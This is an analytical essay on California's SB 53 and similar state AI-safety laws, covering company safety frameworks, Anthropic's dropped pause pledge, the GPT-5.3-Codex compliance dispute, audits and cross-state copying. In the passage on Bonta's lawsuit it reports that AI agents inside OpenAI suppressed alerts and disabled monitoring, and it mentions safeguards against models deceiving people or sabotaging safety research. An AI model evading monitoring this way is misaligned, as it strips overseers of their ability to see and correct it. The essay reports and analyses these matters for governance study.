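A lab that follows one safety framework everywhere has not shown that it could comply with many different state laws. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called this SB 53's biggest danger because he feared "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups could not afford to navigate, according to Industry Insider — California. His firm has also argued that state AI laws could violate the Constitution by excessively burdening interstate commerce, the United States Studies Centre reports.

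Supporters reply that Congress has not acted. Wiener agreed in 2024 that a federal law would be better but doubted that Congress would pass one, and Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". When Newsom signed SB 53, he told legislators that they might need to align it with any later federal law, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Basing several state laws on the same practice reduces the conflict somewhat, because one framework may satisfy them all, but their reporting deadlines still differ.

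A leading lab's experience is a poor guide to what small firms can manage, since a procedure that Anthropic can easily afford might ruin a company with ten employees. Supporters answer this concern by pointing to exemptions. Wiener said in 2024 that SB 1047 was "not looking to cover startups", and he rejected proposals for licenses to train models, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. SB 53 exempts small companies more clearly, through a revenue threshold.

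The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that SB 1047 could hurt even startups it did not cover, wherever the threshold was set. Many startups build products on large models that other companies release openly, and they would suffer if fear of liability led those companies to stop releasing models. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because it creates no new liability for harm. McCune criticized the precedent but acknowledged that SB 53 contained "some thoughtful provisions" for startups.

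Existing practice would be a weaker answer to a free-speech objection. Companies that voluntarily publish their views on the dangers of their products may still object when the state compels them to. American courts are usually more willing to let governments require factual disclosures about a product than statements of opinion, and an assessment of catastrophic risk contains both.

Opponents made little of this point during the campaign. Chamber of Progress complained of "forced transparency", but on commercial and security grounds. NetChoice, a trade group that says its mission is to defend free speech and free enterprise, sent Newsom a veto request on the day he signed SB 53. However, *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025) listed five other bills and not SB 53. Supporters therefore had little need to reply, though they stressed that SB 53 prescribes no technical standards and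 lets companies redact sensitive material. This limits what the state compels a company to publish, but a developer could still challenge the publication duty in court.

The most important objection is that the practice might not reduce risk. Anthropic told legislators in 2024 that its Responsible Scaling Policy was an effective way to manage risk. But two product launches without a catastrophe are little evidence of that, especially since the company also said most models at the time could not yet cause one.

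Supporters of SB 53 usually made a more modest claim. In a statement published by the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, said the law would produce public information that "helps surface signs of threats in a timely manner". On this view, the duties are useful even if current safeguards are inadequate, because officials will learn of threats sooner. This is reasonable, but it depends on officials having the power and the will to act on what they learn. A year after SB 53 passed, Wiener evidently thought that more was necessary. His office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* says the pact he sought with developers would pace their work "until safety research catches up".

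### The charge of protecting leading companies

Critics also use a company's existing practices as an argument against the bill. If a law requires what one company already does, that company pays almost nothing to comply, while its rivals have to hire staff and change their procedures. The company may then support the law because it slows competitors down. Anthropic described much the same effect more favorably when it said SB 53 would create a level playing field. In both descriptions, the law makes rivals bear a cost that the safety-focused lab already bears. The two sides differ mainly on whether the added safety justifies that cost.

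Much of the charge fails because the revenue threshold limits the duty to publish a framework mostly to companies that can afford it. Anthropic's own record on thresholds is mixed. In 2024 it asked California to let an agency narrow SB 1047 over time by raising its threshold. In 2025 it suggested a lower revenue threshold than SB 53's, which would have covered more of its smaller rivals.

Larger companies keep some advantage even among those the law covers. If compliance costs every developer $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but 0.02 percent for one with $50 billion. A growing company also has a reason to avoid crossing the threshold. These effects favor all very large companies, not only the one whose practices the law copied.

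In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring and stronger cybersecurity while developers train and test their models. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, said the costs could form a regulatory "moat" around established companies. He expected the costs to fall on independent developers and "smaller upstarts". OpenAI had already paid for such safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, and said they had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law requiring the same of competitors would therefore remove a disadvantage OpenAI had taken on, whatever its motives.

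Whether Kimura's prediction holds depends on which companies the new duties would cover. If California added them to the framework duty, the revenue threshold would exempt most of the upstarts he had in mind. If California added them to the duty to report incidents, they would also cover frontier developers with little revenue, though those developers would not face civil penalties. Lehane's 2025 letter asked California to exempt smaller developers from burdensome rules, which at least fits the first option.

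Kimura himself accepted that the safeguards might be necessary as models become more capable, even if they also helped OpenAI. "Both of those statements can exist at the same time," he said. A suspicious motive is a good reason to examine a proposal's threshold and cost, but it isn't evidence that the proposal would fail to prevent another attack.

### What two bills can show

The votes give limited support to the idea that SB 53 passed because it copied what companies already did. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 49 to 15. It passed the Senate by 29 to 9. Opposition to SB 53 was about half as large in the Assembly but hardly changed in the Senate. Both bills had comfortable majorities, but the governor signed only SB 53.

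Other things had also changed by the time Newsom signed SB 53. The bill left out SB 1047's liability and shutdown duties, which had drawn the fiercest criticism. It also followed a report from an expert group that Newsom had convened. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) called the law "responsive to the recommendations" of that report in its signing announcement, which directly addressed his complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. Wiener also worked with Newsom's office on the new bill and appealed directly to the major AI companies, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), a press report reposted on a blog. Wiener said he had received no such input in 2024 in time to use it.

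Two bills are too few to separate the effects of these changes. A modest transparency bill with an expert report and the governor's support might have passed even if no company had published a framework. Existing practice may also have helped the bill indirectly, by giving the expert group something to recommend and giving OpenAI and Meta less reason to oppose the bill in public.

The two cases show that claiming to codify existing practice is not enough to get a bill enacted, because Wiener made that claim for a bill that failed. They also suggest that it matters how much of the bill the claim covers. In 2024 opponents could concede that companies tested their models and still attack the shutdown and liability rules. In 2025 the audits were most open to attack, and legislators removed them. The argument did not win over trade groups, which opposed both bills.

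A bill with an unfamiliar duty and similar political support would be a better test. Illinois comes closest, and its rule on outside evaluation suggests that a duty can become law even when the industry has no settled practice for meeting it.

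## Holding a company to a document it can rewrite

California's SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its safety framework, but the developer can change the framework whenever it likes. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. The section does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification, and the same rule applies whether the change strengthens or weakens the framework.

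A company has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the change, so the public may learn of it late. Suppose a company has promised to withhold any model that gives testers substantial help with a biological weapon. It deletes the promise on March 1, releases such a model on March 2, and publishes the new framework on March 30 with a paragraph about competition. For four weeks, the public would read a promise the company had already withdrawn. The Attorney General could argue that the company still had to comply with the published version, and that leaving the old text online was misleading. The company would reply that the Legislature had expressly given it 30 days. If the company instead published the change on March 1 and released the model the next day, the Attorney General could make neither argument.

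In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, two cases tested this arrangement. Anthropic openly withdrew a well-known promise, and a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking a promise, which OpenAI denied having made.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy describing what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. In announcing the framework, the company praised SB 53 for ensuring that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable".

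Anthropic abandoned one of its own about two months later. Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new policies on the blog of GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. The main differences they found were:

| Subject | Before | RSP 3.0 |
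|---|---|---|
| Pausing if safeguards are inadequate | Pledged, with an escape clause | Dropped |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Tiers for two levels beyond current capabilities | The next level only |
| Protecting model weights from theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing Level 3 protections | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
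| Radiological and nuclear risks | Covered | Removed |
| Reports on the overall level of risk | None | Every three to six months |

Anthropic's announcement of the FCF describes risk tiers, mitigations, protection of model weights and responses to safety incidents, but does not mention a pledge to pause. The company's February post on the new RSP cites the FCF as its answer to legal requirements and mentions no change to it. If the pledge was only in the RSP, SB 53's rule on changes did not apply when Anthropic removed it. If the pledge was also in the FCF, the law would have required Anthropic to publish the change and a justification. Anthropic published the change to the RSP and a justification on the day the new version took effect. California could not have made the company keep the pledge in either case.

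SB 53 bans misleading statements, so Anthropic would risk breaking the law if it claimed to follow the RSP, its voluntary policy, while ignoring it. But the ban only requires honesty, so a company can give up a safeguard without violating it if the company announces the change.

The legal document now covers some risks that the voluntary one does not. Anthropic said in December that the FCF covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. RSP 3.0 leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old version kept under assessment but did not make a formal category. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes these dangers, so Anthropic could not simply drop them from its legal framework, though it could still choose how to handle them.

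The publication rule would have been more useful in an earlier dispute. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned a promise about Level 4, the tier above its strictest current safeguards. The company's web page on past versions of the RSP did not explicitly point out the change, though a linked document showing the edits discussed it. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its legal framework to publish the new text and its reasons "clearly and conspicuously". Companies that make such changes hard to find would have to disclose them more openly, even if Anthropic's conduct in 2026 already met the standard.

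### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic attributed the change to the difficulty of meeting the RSP's higher levels, not to legal risk. It said the policy had worked in some ways, since the company had built stronger safeguards to meet its own Level 3 standard at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of the first version. For the higher levels, Anthropic cited a study by the research organization RAND, which found that the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

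Anthropic also had trouble telling when a model crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that it was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but this had not happened, given the uncertain evidence and a political climate hostile to regulation.

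Williams and Freund describe the main justification as a collective action problem. If Anthropic paused while its rivals continued, less careful companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. They also report the argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict promise can therefore distort the assessments it depends on, and legal penalties would make this worse.

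They first reacted negatively but came to a more favorable view. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, partly because an escape clause let it relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow in practice. They also valued the new reports, in which Anthropic must explain its decisions to proceed and cover some models it uses only internally. But they still have serious concerns. A pause would have alerted governments more forcefully than a report, other companies might weaken their promises without adding any transparency, and Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

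In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi is harsher, writing that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" that could stop a release and relying on arguments it finds reasonable. He still thinks breaking a commitment officially is more honest than breaking it silently later. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the pledge was binding despite the escape clause.

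Anthropic's collective action argument is a better reason to write the pledge into law than to abandon it. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, but a legal duty would apply to every company the law covers. Legislators instead required practices that Anthropic could keep up alone, such as publishing a framework, and left pausing voluntary, even though Anthropic said it could not do that alone. Williams and Freund make the related point that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

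### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and thereby broken SB 53.

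OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy. But OpenAI acknowledged that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant.

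Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before releasing the model. It also doubted OpenAI's factual claim, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. OpenAI accepted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

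A court would first have to decide what the framework required. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. The law's good-faith exemption would not clearly help OpenAI on the main allegation, because it covers false or misleading statements and does not mention failure to comply. Even if the court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to decide whether the company could rely on indirect tests to rule out autonomy.

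If the safety report added a condition that OpenAI's framework had not contained, that looks like a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. If the report merely explained the existing rule, OpenAI had not changed its framework. A company can therefore avoid admitting that it has weakened its framework by calling the change a clarification.

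OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute, without changing the model or its safeguards, by adding the condition to its framework the day before the release and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary, without "violating or lying about it."

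As of mid-November 2026, California does not appear to have announced any finding or penalty over the allegation. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office later subpoenaed OpenAI, but the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) said only that the department was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws, without naming SB 53.

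Bonta's November lawsuit relies on older law. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants the company to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices, and he cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The article mentions neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor SB 53. The later incidents show why safeguards against deception matter, but not whether GPT-5.3-Codex had enough autonomy to need them in February. The first public allegation that a developer broke its framework has therefore produced no official answer about how courts should interpret such a framework.

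### How legal force changes a company's choices

A company that regrets a promise can keep it, break it secretly, or withdraw it openly. SB 53 makes a secret breach riskier but still lets companies withdraw promises openly. To illustrate the possible effect with invented figures, suppose that keeping a promise would cost a company $20 million and withdrawing it openly would cost $10 million in lost trust. A secret breach would cost $30 million in lost business and staff if outsiders discovered it.

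If the promise is voluntary and outsiders have a 20 percent chance of discovering a breach, the expected cost of breaking it secretly is:

0.2 × $30 million = $6 million

The company would break the promise. Now suppose that a law adds a fine of $1 million and that protections for whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery to 50 percent:

0.5 × ($30 million + $1 million) = $15.5 million

Open withdrawal is now the cheapest choice, at $10 million. The public knows that the safeguard is gone, and customers, employees and legislators can respond, but the company still doesn't provide it. The company would keep the promise only if both alternatives cost more than $20 million, and SB 53 does little to make open withdrawal more expensive.

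The result also depends on how easily outsiders can discover a breach. If the law raised the chance of discovery only to 30 percent, the expected cost of a secret breach would be $9.3 million, and the company would still prefer it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. A watchdog group made the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, and much of the material for the dispute came from OpenAI's own safety report. A breach that left no trace in a published document would be harder to find.

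Companies can anticipate all of this when they write their frameworks. Besides using vaguer language, a company could move its more ambitious promises into a separate voluntary policy. It would still get much of the same goodwill, and it could break those promises without violating the duty to comply, provided it does not mislead the public.

Companies still have reasons to keep their promises specific. Precise rules help employees know what to do, and a company with a record of following them may win over customers and governments more easily. Anthropic said that its RSP had forced it to treat safeguards as requirements for launching models. A framework without specific commitments would lose that benefit. The legal pressure toward vagueness is therefore only one of several influences, and its strength depends on how seriously companies take the risk of enforcement.

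### Frameworks before and after January 2026

The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared safety frameworks in November 2025, providing a baseline from before SB 53 took effect. The versions it used for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all predated Newsom's signing of the law. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* surveyed twelve published policies in December and found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of them. When the law took effect, the frameworks therefore mostly covered its central subjects, although many did so loosely.

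OpenAI's documents show the clearest change since then. On May 28, 2026, the company published a second framework for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI says it has two because the legal document also serves as a public summary for the EU's Code of Practice, while the Preparedness Framework uses definitions that do not depend on legal computing thresholds.

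The legal framework gives an outsider less to enforce on the point disputed in February. It sets out three tiers of cyber capability but requires no particular safeguard for any of them. OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate safety mitigations", which it adapts to the model and the planned release. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier through "a holistic judgment" of the evidence, and it "may" consult outside experts. It describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory and liable to change substantially. If the Midas Project brought the same complaint about a new model today, OpenAI could answer that the Preparedness Framework is not the document it has designated under SB 53.

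OpenAI states in its legal framework that if the remaining risk from a model exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" unless further measures reduce the risk sufficiently. The company decides what is acceptable, but this is still a promise to withhold a dangerous model. SB 53 contains no such condition, so the EU Code, which has a similar one, probably helps explain why OpenAI made the promise.

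OpenAI also specifies how it will change the document. Several executives and the Safety Advisory Group may propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. The company will present material updates to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a justification within 30 days. This is better than an informal process, but everyone who checks the changes belongs to OpenAI or its parent foundation.

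The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could make decisions. xAI had no procedure linking the crossing of a threshold to a decision about deployment, which made its thresholds effectively non-binding. A company with a framework like that risks little under the duty to comply with it, however dangerous its models are.

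The institute found that four of these companies had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, which fits the prediction that giving commitments legal force encourages companies to retreat from them. But this is weak evidence that SB 53 caused the retreat. Some of the companies made their pledges conditional on what competitors did, which points to commercial pressure. Anthropic had also begun to loosen its pledge before California introduced the bill. Williams and Freund note that the first RSP allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

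The two companies' decision to separate their legal and voluntary documents is more directly connected to the law. Anthropic and OpenAI can now revise or break the promises in their voluntary policies without breaching the frameworks that California enforces. The separation does not prove that either company wanted to avoid liability, since both had to satisfy several sets of rules.

### Ways to limit rewriting

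Legislators could set minimum content that no company may remove from its document. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards". A stronger law could require measurable thresholds, a set response when a model crosses one, and a named person with the power to stop a release. OpenAI's promise not to deploy models with unacceptable risks suggests that companies will accept some firm commitments when outside rules call for them.

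The drawbacks of this remedy depend on what the rule covers. A rule about who can stop a release would stay useful as the technology changed, and officials could easily check compliance. Numerical thresholds are harder to write into law. Anthropic could not tell from its own tests whether some models had crossed the thresholds it had written, and a legislature would know less about those tests than the company. Companies might also focus on meeting the listed requirements while a new danger developed that the requirements didn't cover.

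A regulator could instead review whether each framework is adequate. This would catch a document that covered every required subject with empty promises, and the regulator could raise its expectations as methods improved. Qualified staff would be hard to hire because the companies can usually pay them more. A slow review could delay releases, while a superficial one might let a developer claim that the state had approved its safety practices. Outside auditors could supply some of the expertise, but an auditor that checks only whether a company follows its framework cannot correct a weak framework.

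The regulator might also examine the models themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares two federal proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June 2026. OpenAI's proposal would not let the evaluator block a deployment. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse deployments that failed testing, under a regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A company could not escape such a test by editing its framework. But the tests would have to be good enough to justify stopping a product, and Anthropic's experience with biological risks suggests that some are not.

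Requiring approval only when a company weakens its framework would take less work than reviewing every document, and it would directly address the weakening that SB 53 permits. But it would also make new promises harder to withdraw, giving companies even more reason not to make them. A regulator would also often struggle to tell whether a change weakens a framework. RSP 3.0, for example, removed the pledge to pause but added regular risk reports, and Williams and Freund changed their minds about its overall effect after studying it closely.

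Legislators could avoid some of those problems by requiring notice before a change takes effect. A company would publish a weaker framework 30 days before it took effect and follow the old one in the meantime. The Attorney General could not stop the change, but a company could no longer withdraw a safeguard just before a release that the safeguard would have blocked. The main drawback is delay, which would also affect sensible corrections to mistaken rules. Exempting changes that only strengthen protection would reduce the delay, although companies would then argue over which changes qualified.

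The remaining option is a separate duty not to deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. An early version of New York's RAISE Act included such a ban, but the final version dropped it. A developer that rewrote its framework would still owe the duty, and a company with careful procedures could use them as evidence that it had acted reasonably. This would partly reverse the incentive under SB 53, because a detailed framework could help a company in court as well as expose it to penalties.

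Such a duty would be the hardest of these remedies to pass, because it resembles the reasonable care standard that helped make SB 1047 controversial. It would bring the same legal uncertainty, and judges would have to weigh disputed technical evidence about events that may never have happened. A cautious company might withhold a useful model to avoid a lawsuit.

Bonta's nuisance claim against OpenAI will test a similar approach without a new statute. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The court can consider whether OpenAI's conduct endangered the public, regardless of what the company wrote in its framework. But Bonta sued only after the attack. A duty that applied before deployment could give the state grounds to act before a model harmed anyone.

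## Checking whether the first law holds later laws down

Legislators could close many of the gaps in SB 53 by amending it or by passing stronger laws elsewhere. Critics worry that SB 53 makes this less likely by anchoring later laws, meaning that they end up weaker than they would have been without it. Nobody can observe what New York would have done if California had passed nothing, so the evidence must come from the order in which bills changed, the wording they share and the reasons lawmakers gave.

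Similarity between the first law and a later one does not prove that the first held the later one down, because copying can also make a law stricter than the one legislators would otherwise have passed.

### Signs of anchoring and how it might work

Three observations would support the idea that SB 53 holds later laws down:

- Legislators weaken a provision after SB 53's final text is public, and not before.
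- The new wording or numbers match SB 53's where nothing else explains the match.
- Lawmakers or lobbyists cite SB 53 as the reason for the change.

It would count against anchoring if the provision had already been dropped before SB 53 was finished, if a later state went further despite similar opposition, or if California strengthened its own rules.

The first law could hold later laws down because other states copy it. A text that one governor has already signed is a safe starting point for a drafter in another state, and companies that have to comply with it will usually prefer the next state to use the same words. If states are copying, we would expect later bills to repeat the first law's numbers and definitions, including those that matter little for safety.

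Bills could also come to need a safety-focused lab's endorsement to pass. A sponsor who believes that a bill will fail without Anthropic's support has to drop whatever Anthropic won't accept, so the law can require no more than Anthropic itself proposes. If this is happening, bills should lose the provisions that Anthropic objects to and keep those that only other companies oppose.

Or lawmakers might judge what is reasonable by what companies already do. A duty that no company had already taken on would then look extreme even if no lab opposed it, and proposals for such duties would probably fail in one state after another.

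Compulsory third-party audits are a good test of these explanations. Developers had no established practice of submitting to audits, and Anthropic left outside evaluation out of its July 2025 proposal, but legislators in several states still tried to require audits.

### The audit in California and New York

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an audit requirement to SB 53 on July 16, 2025, and approved the bill 9 to 0 despite renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether the company had followed its safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the company's practices. The company would have kept the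 full report and sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days.

The committee gave two reasons that bear on anchoring. First, it compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and called RAISE's audits arguably the most significant difference between the two. At this stage, New York's example was leading California toward a stricter bill. Second, the committee accepted that few qualified auditors existed but did not think this justified leaving audits out. It argued that government should encourage new markets that serve the public when economic forces do not support them, and it chose 2030 to give auditors four years to prepare. The committee therefore did not treat existing practice as the limit of what is reasonable.

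The audit requirement lasted less than two months. LegiScan records further amendments on September 2 and September 5, and by the committee's next hearing, on September 11, the audits had gone. The committee listed their removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators made several other concessions in the same period:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
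- The revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Contractors lost the whistleblower protection that employees kept.
- Risk assessments of internal use, which companies would have had to publish, became confidential summaries for the state.

No American state had a frontier AI law at the time, so no earlier law can have held SB 53 down. Opposition was enough to remove the audits. Removing them didn't win open support, at least not immediately. The California Senate Rules Committee still listed eight business groups as opponents on September 9, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, although some may not have had time to update their positions.

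The revenue threshold is the clearest sign of a lab's influence on the bill. Nine days after Anthropic published its July 2025 proposal, the committee put the proposal's example figure of $100 million into SB 53 and cited Anthropic as a source. But legislators later raised the threshold, which exempted companies that Anthropic had been willing to cover. Although Anthropic endorsed the bill, the companies and trade groups that opposed it had more influence on this point.

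The removal of mandatory audits from New York's RAISE bill is harder to date. CSIS reports that the first text's requirement for outside evaluation met "fierce opposition" and was not in the signed law. In July 2025, the California committee wrote as though the audits were still in the bill that New York's legislature had passed the month before, but its footnote cites an early amended version. If legislators removed the audits before passing the bill in June, SB 53's final text cannot be the cause, because it did not exist until September. If the audits were removed during negotiations with the governor that autumn, SB 53 could have contributed.

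### The audit that survived in Illinois

Illinois acted last of the three states and kept the audit requirement. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes SB 315 as a broadly bipartisan bill and records that the legislature had finished work on it by the end of May 2026. The bill requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The 2028 date is two years earlier than the one California's legislators considered and then abandoned.

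The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to Wilson Sonsini, a developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. An auditor could therefore check whether a developer had used a redaction to hide a weak safeguard, which readers of the public framework cannot do.

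Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks, and Morrison Foerster reads it the same way. Skadden describes a broader audit that covers the developer's internal controls and its obligations under the act. On either reading, the auditor checks the company's compliance. None of the three firms describes a duty to test a model or to decide whether the framework is strict enough.

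The record across the states is mixed:

| Bill | Outside audit or evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Required every year | Vetoed |
| New York RAISE Act, first text (2025) | Required | Gone from the signed law |
| California SB 53, July 2025 | Required every year from 2030 | Gone by September 2025 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Disclosure only | Not yet approved as of June 2026 |
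| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Required every year from 2028 | Law |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Required | In an early stage as of June 2026 |

Anchoring alone does not explain this order. California had no earlier law to copy when it dropped its audit requirement, while Illinois kept its own even though neither of the two earlier laws had one. The Illinois requirement also counts against the idea that lawmakers won't go beyond existing practice, since the industry still had no established system of audits in May 2026.

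But the rest of the Illinois law looks largely copied. Latham & Watkins calls the audit the act's "most significant departure" from the California and New York laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized". Illinois still lets each company write its own framework and decide how much risk to accept. Legislators improved how these promises are checked but did not require stronger promises. If SB 53 has an anchoring effect, it may be on the content of frameworks, where no later state has gone much further than it did.

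CSIS reports that the restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which came before Illinois voted, significantly increased the federal government's concern about frontier AI. The release may also have made a stricter bill easier to pass in Illinois. That could have outweighed any limiting effect of SB 53, so the Illinois law does not prove that SB 53 had no effect there. Without SB 53, Illinois might have gone further and banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models.

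The audit requirement has also not yet been put into practice. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the framework and audit duties start on the same day, so Illinois gives companies no set period to use their frameworks before audits begin. Until 2028, companies can lobby the legislature to delay or narrow the audit requirement, much as they persuaded California to remove its audit requirement. Illinois is good evidence that a legislature can pass a stricter law than SB 53, but weaker evidence that a stricter duty will last.

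### New York's changes to the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act is a second test, because its sponsors wrote much of it before SB 53 was final and then changed it. In New York, the governor and the legislature often agree on revisions, called chapter amendments, that the legislature enacts after the governor signs the bill. The comparison below follows CSIS in treating the signed text and its chapter amendment together as the final version.

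| Provision | Earlier RAISE text | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial test for developers | $100 million in computing costs for a model | $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue | Mixed |
| Smaller models distilled from larger ones | Covered above $5 million in computing costs | No separate rule | No separate rule | Weaker |
| Outside evaluation | Required | Disclosure | Disclosure | Weaker |
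| Ban on deploying high-risk models | Yes | No | No | Weaker |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Weaker |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | Stronger |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | 100 | 50 | 50 | Stronger |
| Loss of control over a model | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Stronger |

The $500 million threshold is strong evidence of copying. New York's legislators had no obvious reason to choose that exact figure independently, or to switch from computing costs to revenue at the same time. The change to 50 casualties also suggests copying.

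Copying did not always weaken the law, though. The lower casualty figure extends the act to smaller disasters, and the act now covers loss of control, which the earlier text had not listed. New York adopted California's 24-hour deadline for reporting emergencies but kept its own deadline for other incidents, which is shorter than California's. Removing whistleblower protection did weaken the act, but SB 53 includes that protection, so copying California's text cannot explain the removal.

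Even where New York dropped a duty that SB 53 lacks, it may have done so because of problems with the duty rather than to match SB 53. For example, CSIS suggests that legislators probably saw the main flaw in the rule on distilled models. A company could escape the rule by building a small but powerful model with another technique, so naming distillation would soon have made the law out of date.

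The evidence for anchoring is therefore strongest on definitions and thresholds, where the match is exact, because an exact match in a number is hard to explain without copying. It is weakest on the audit and the deployment ban, which matter most to critics, because companies had their own reasons to oppose both and would have done so whatever California had enacted.

### CSIS's suggestion and the other explanations

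CSIS writes only that the New York and Massachusetts bills' move toward SB 53 "may reflect" its proposed lock-in effect. In the same report, CSIS describes Illinois keeping the audit.

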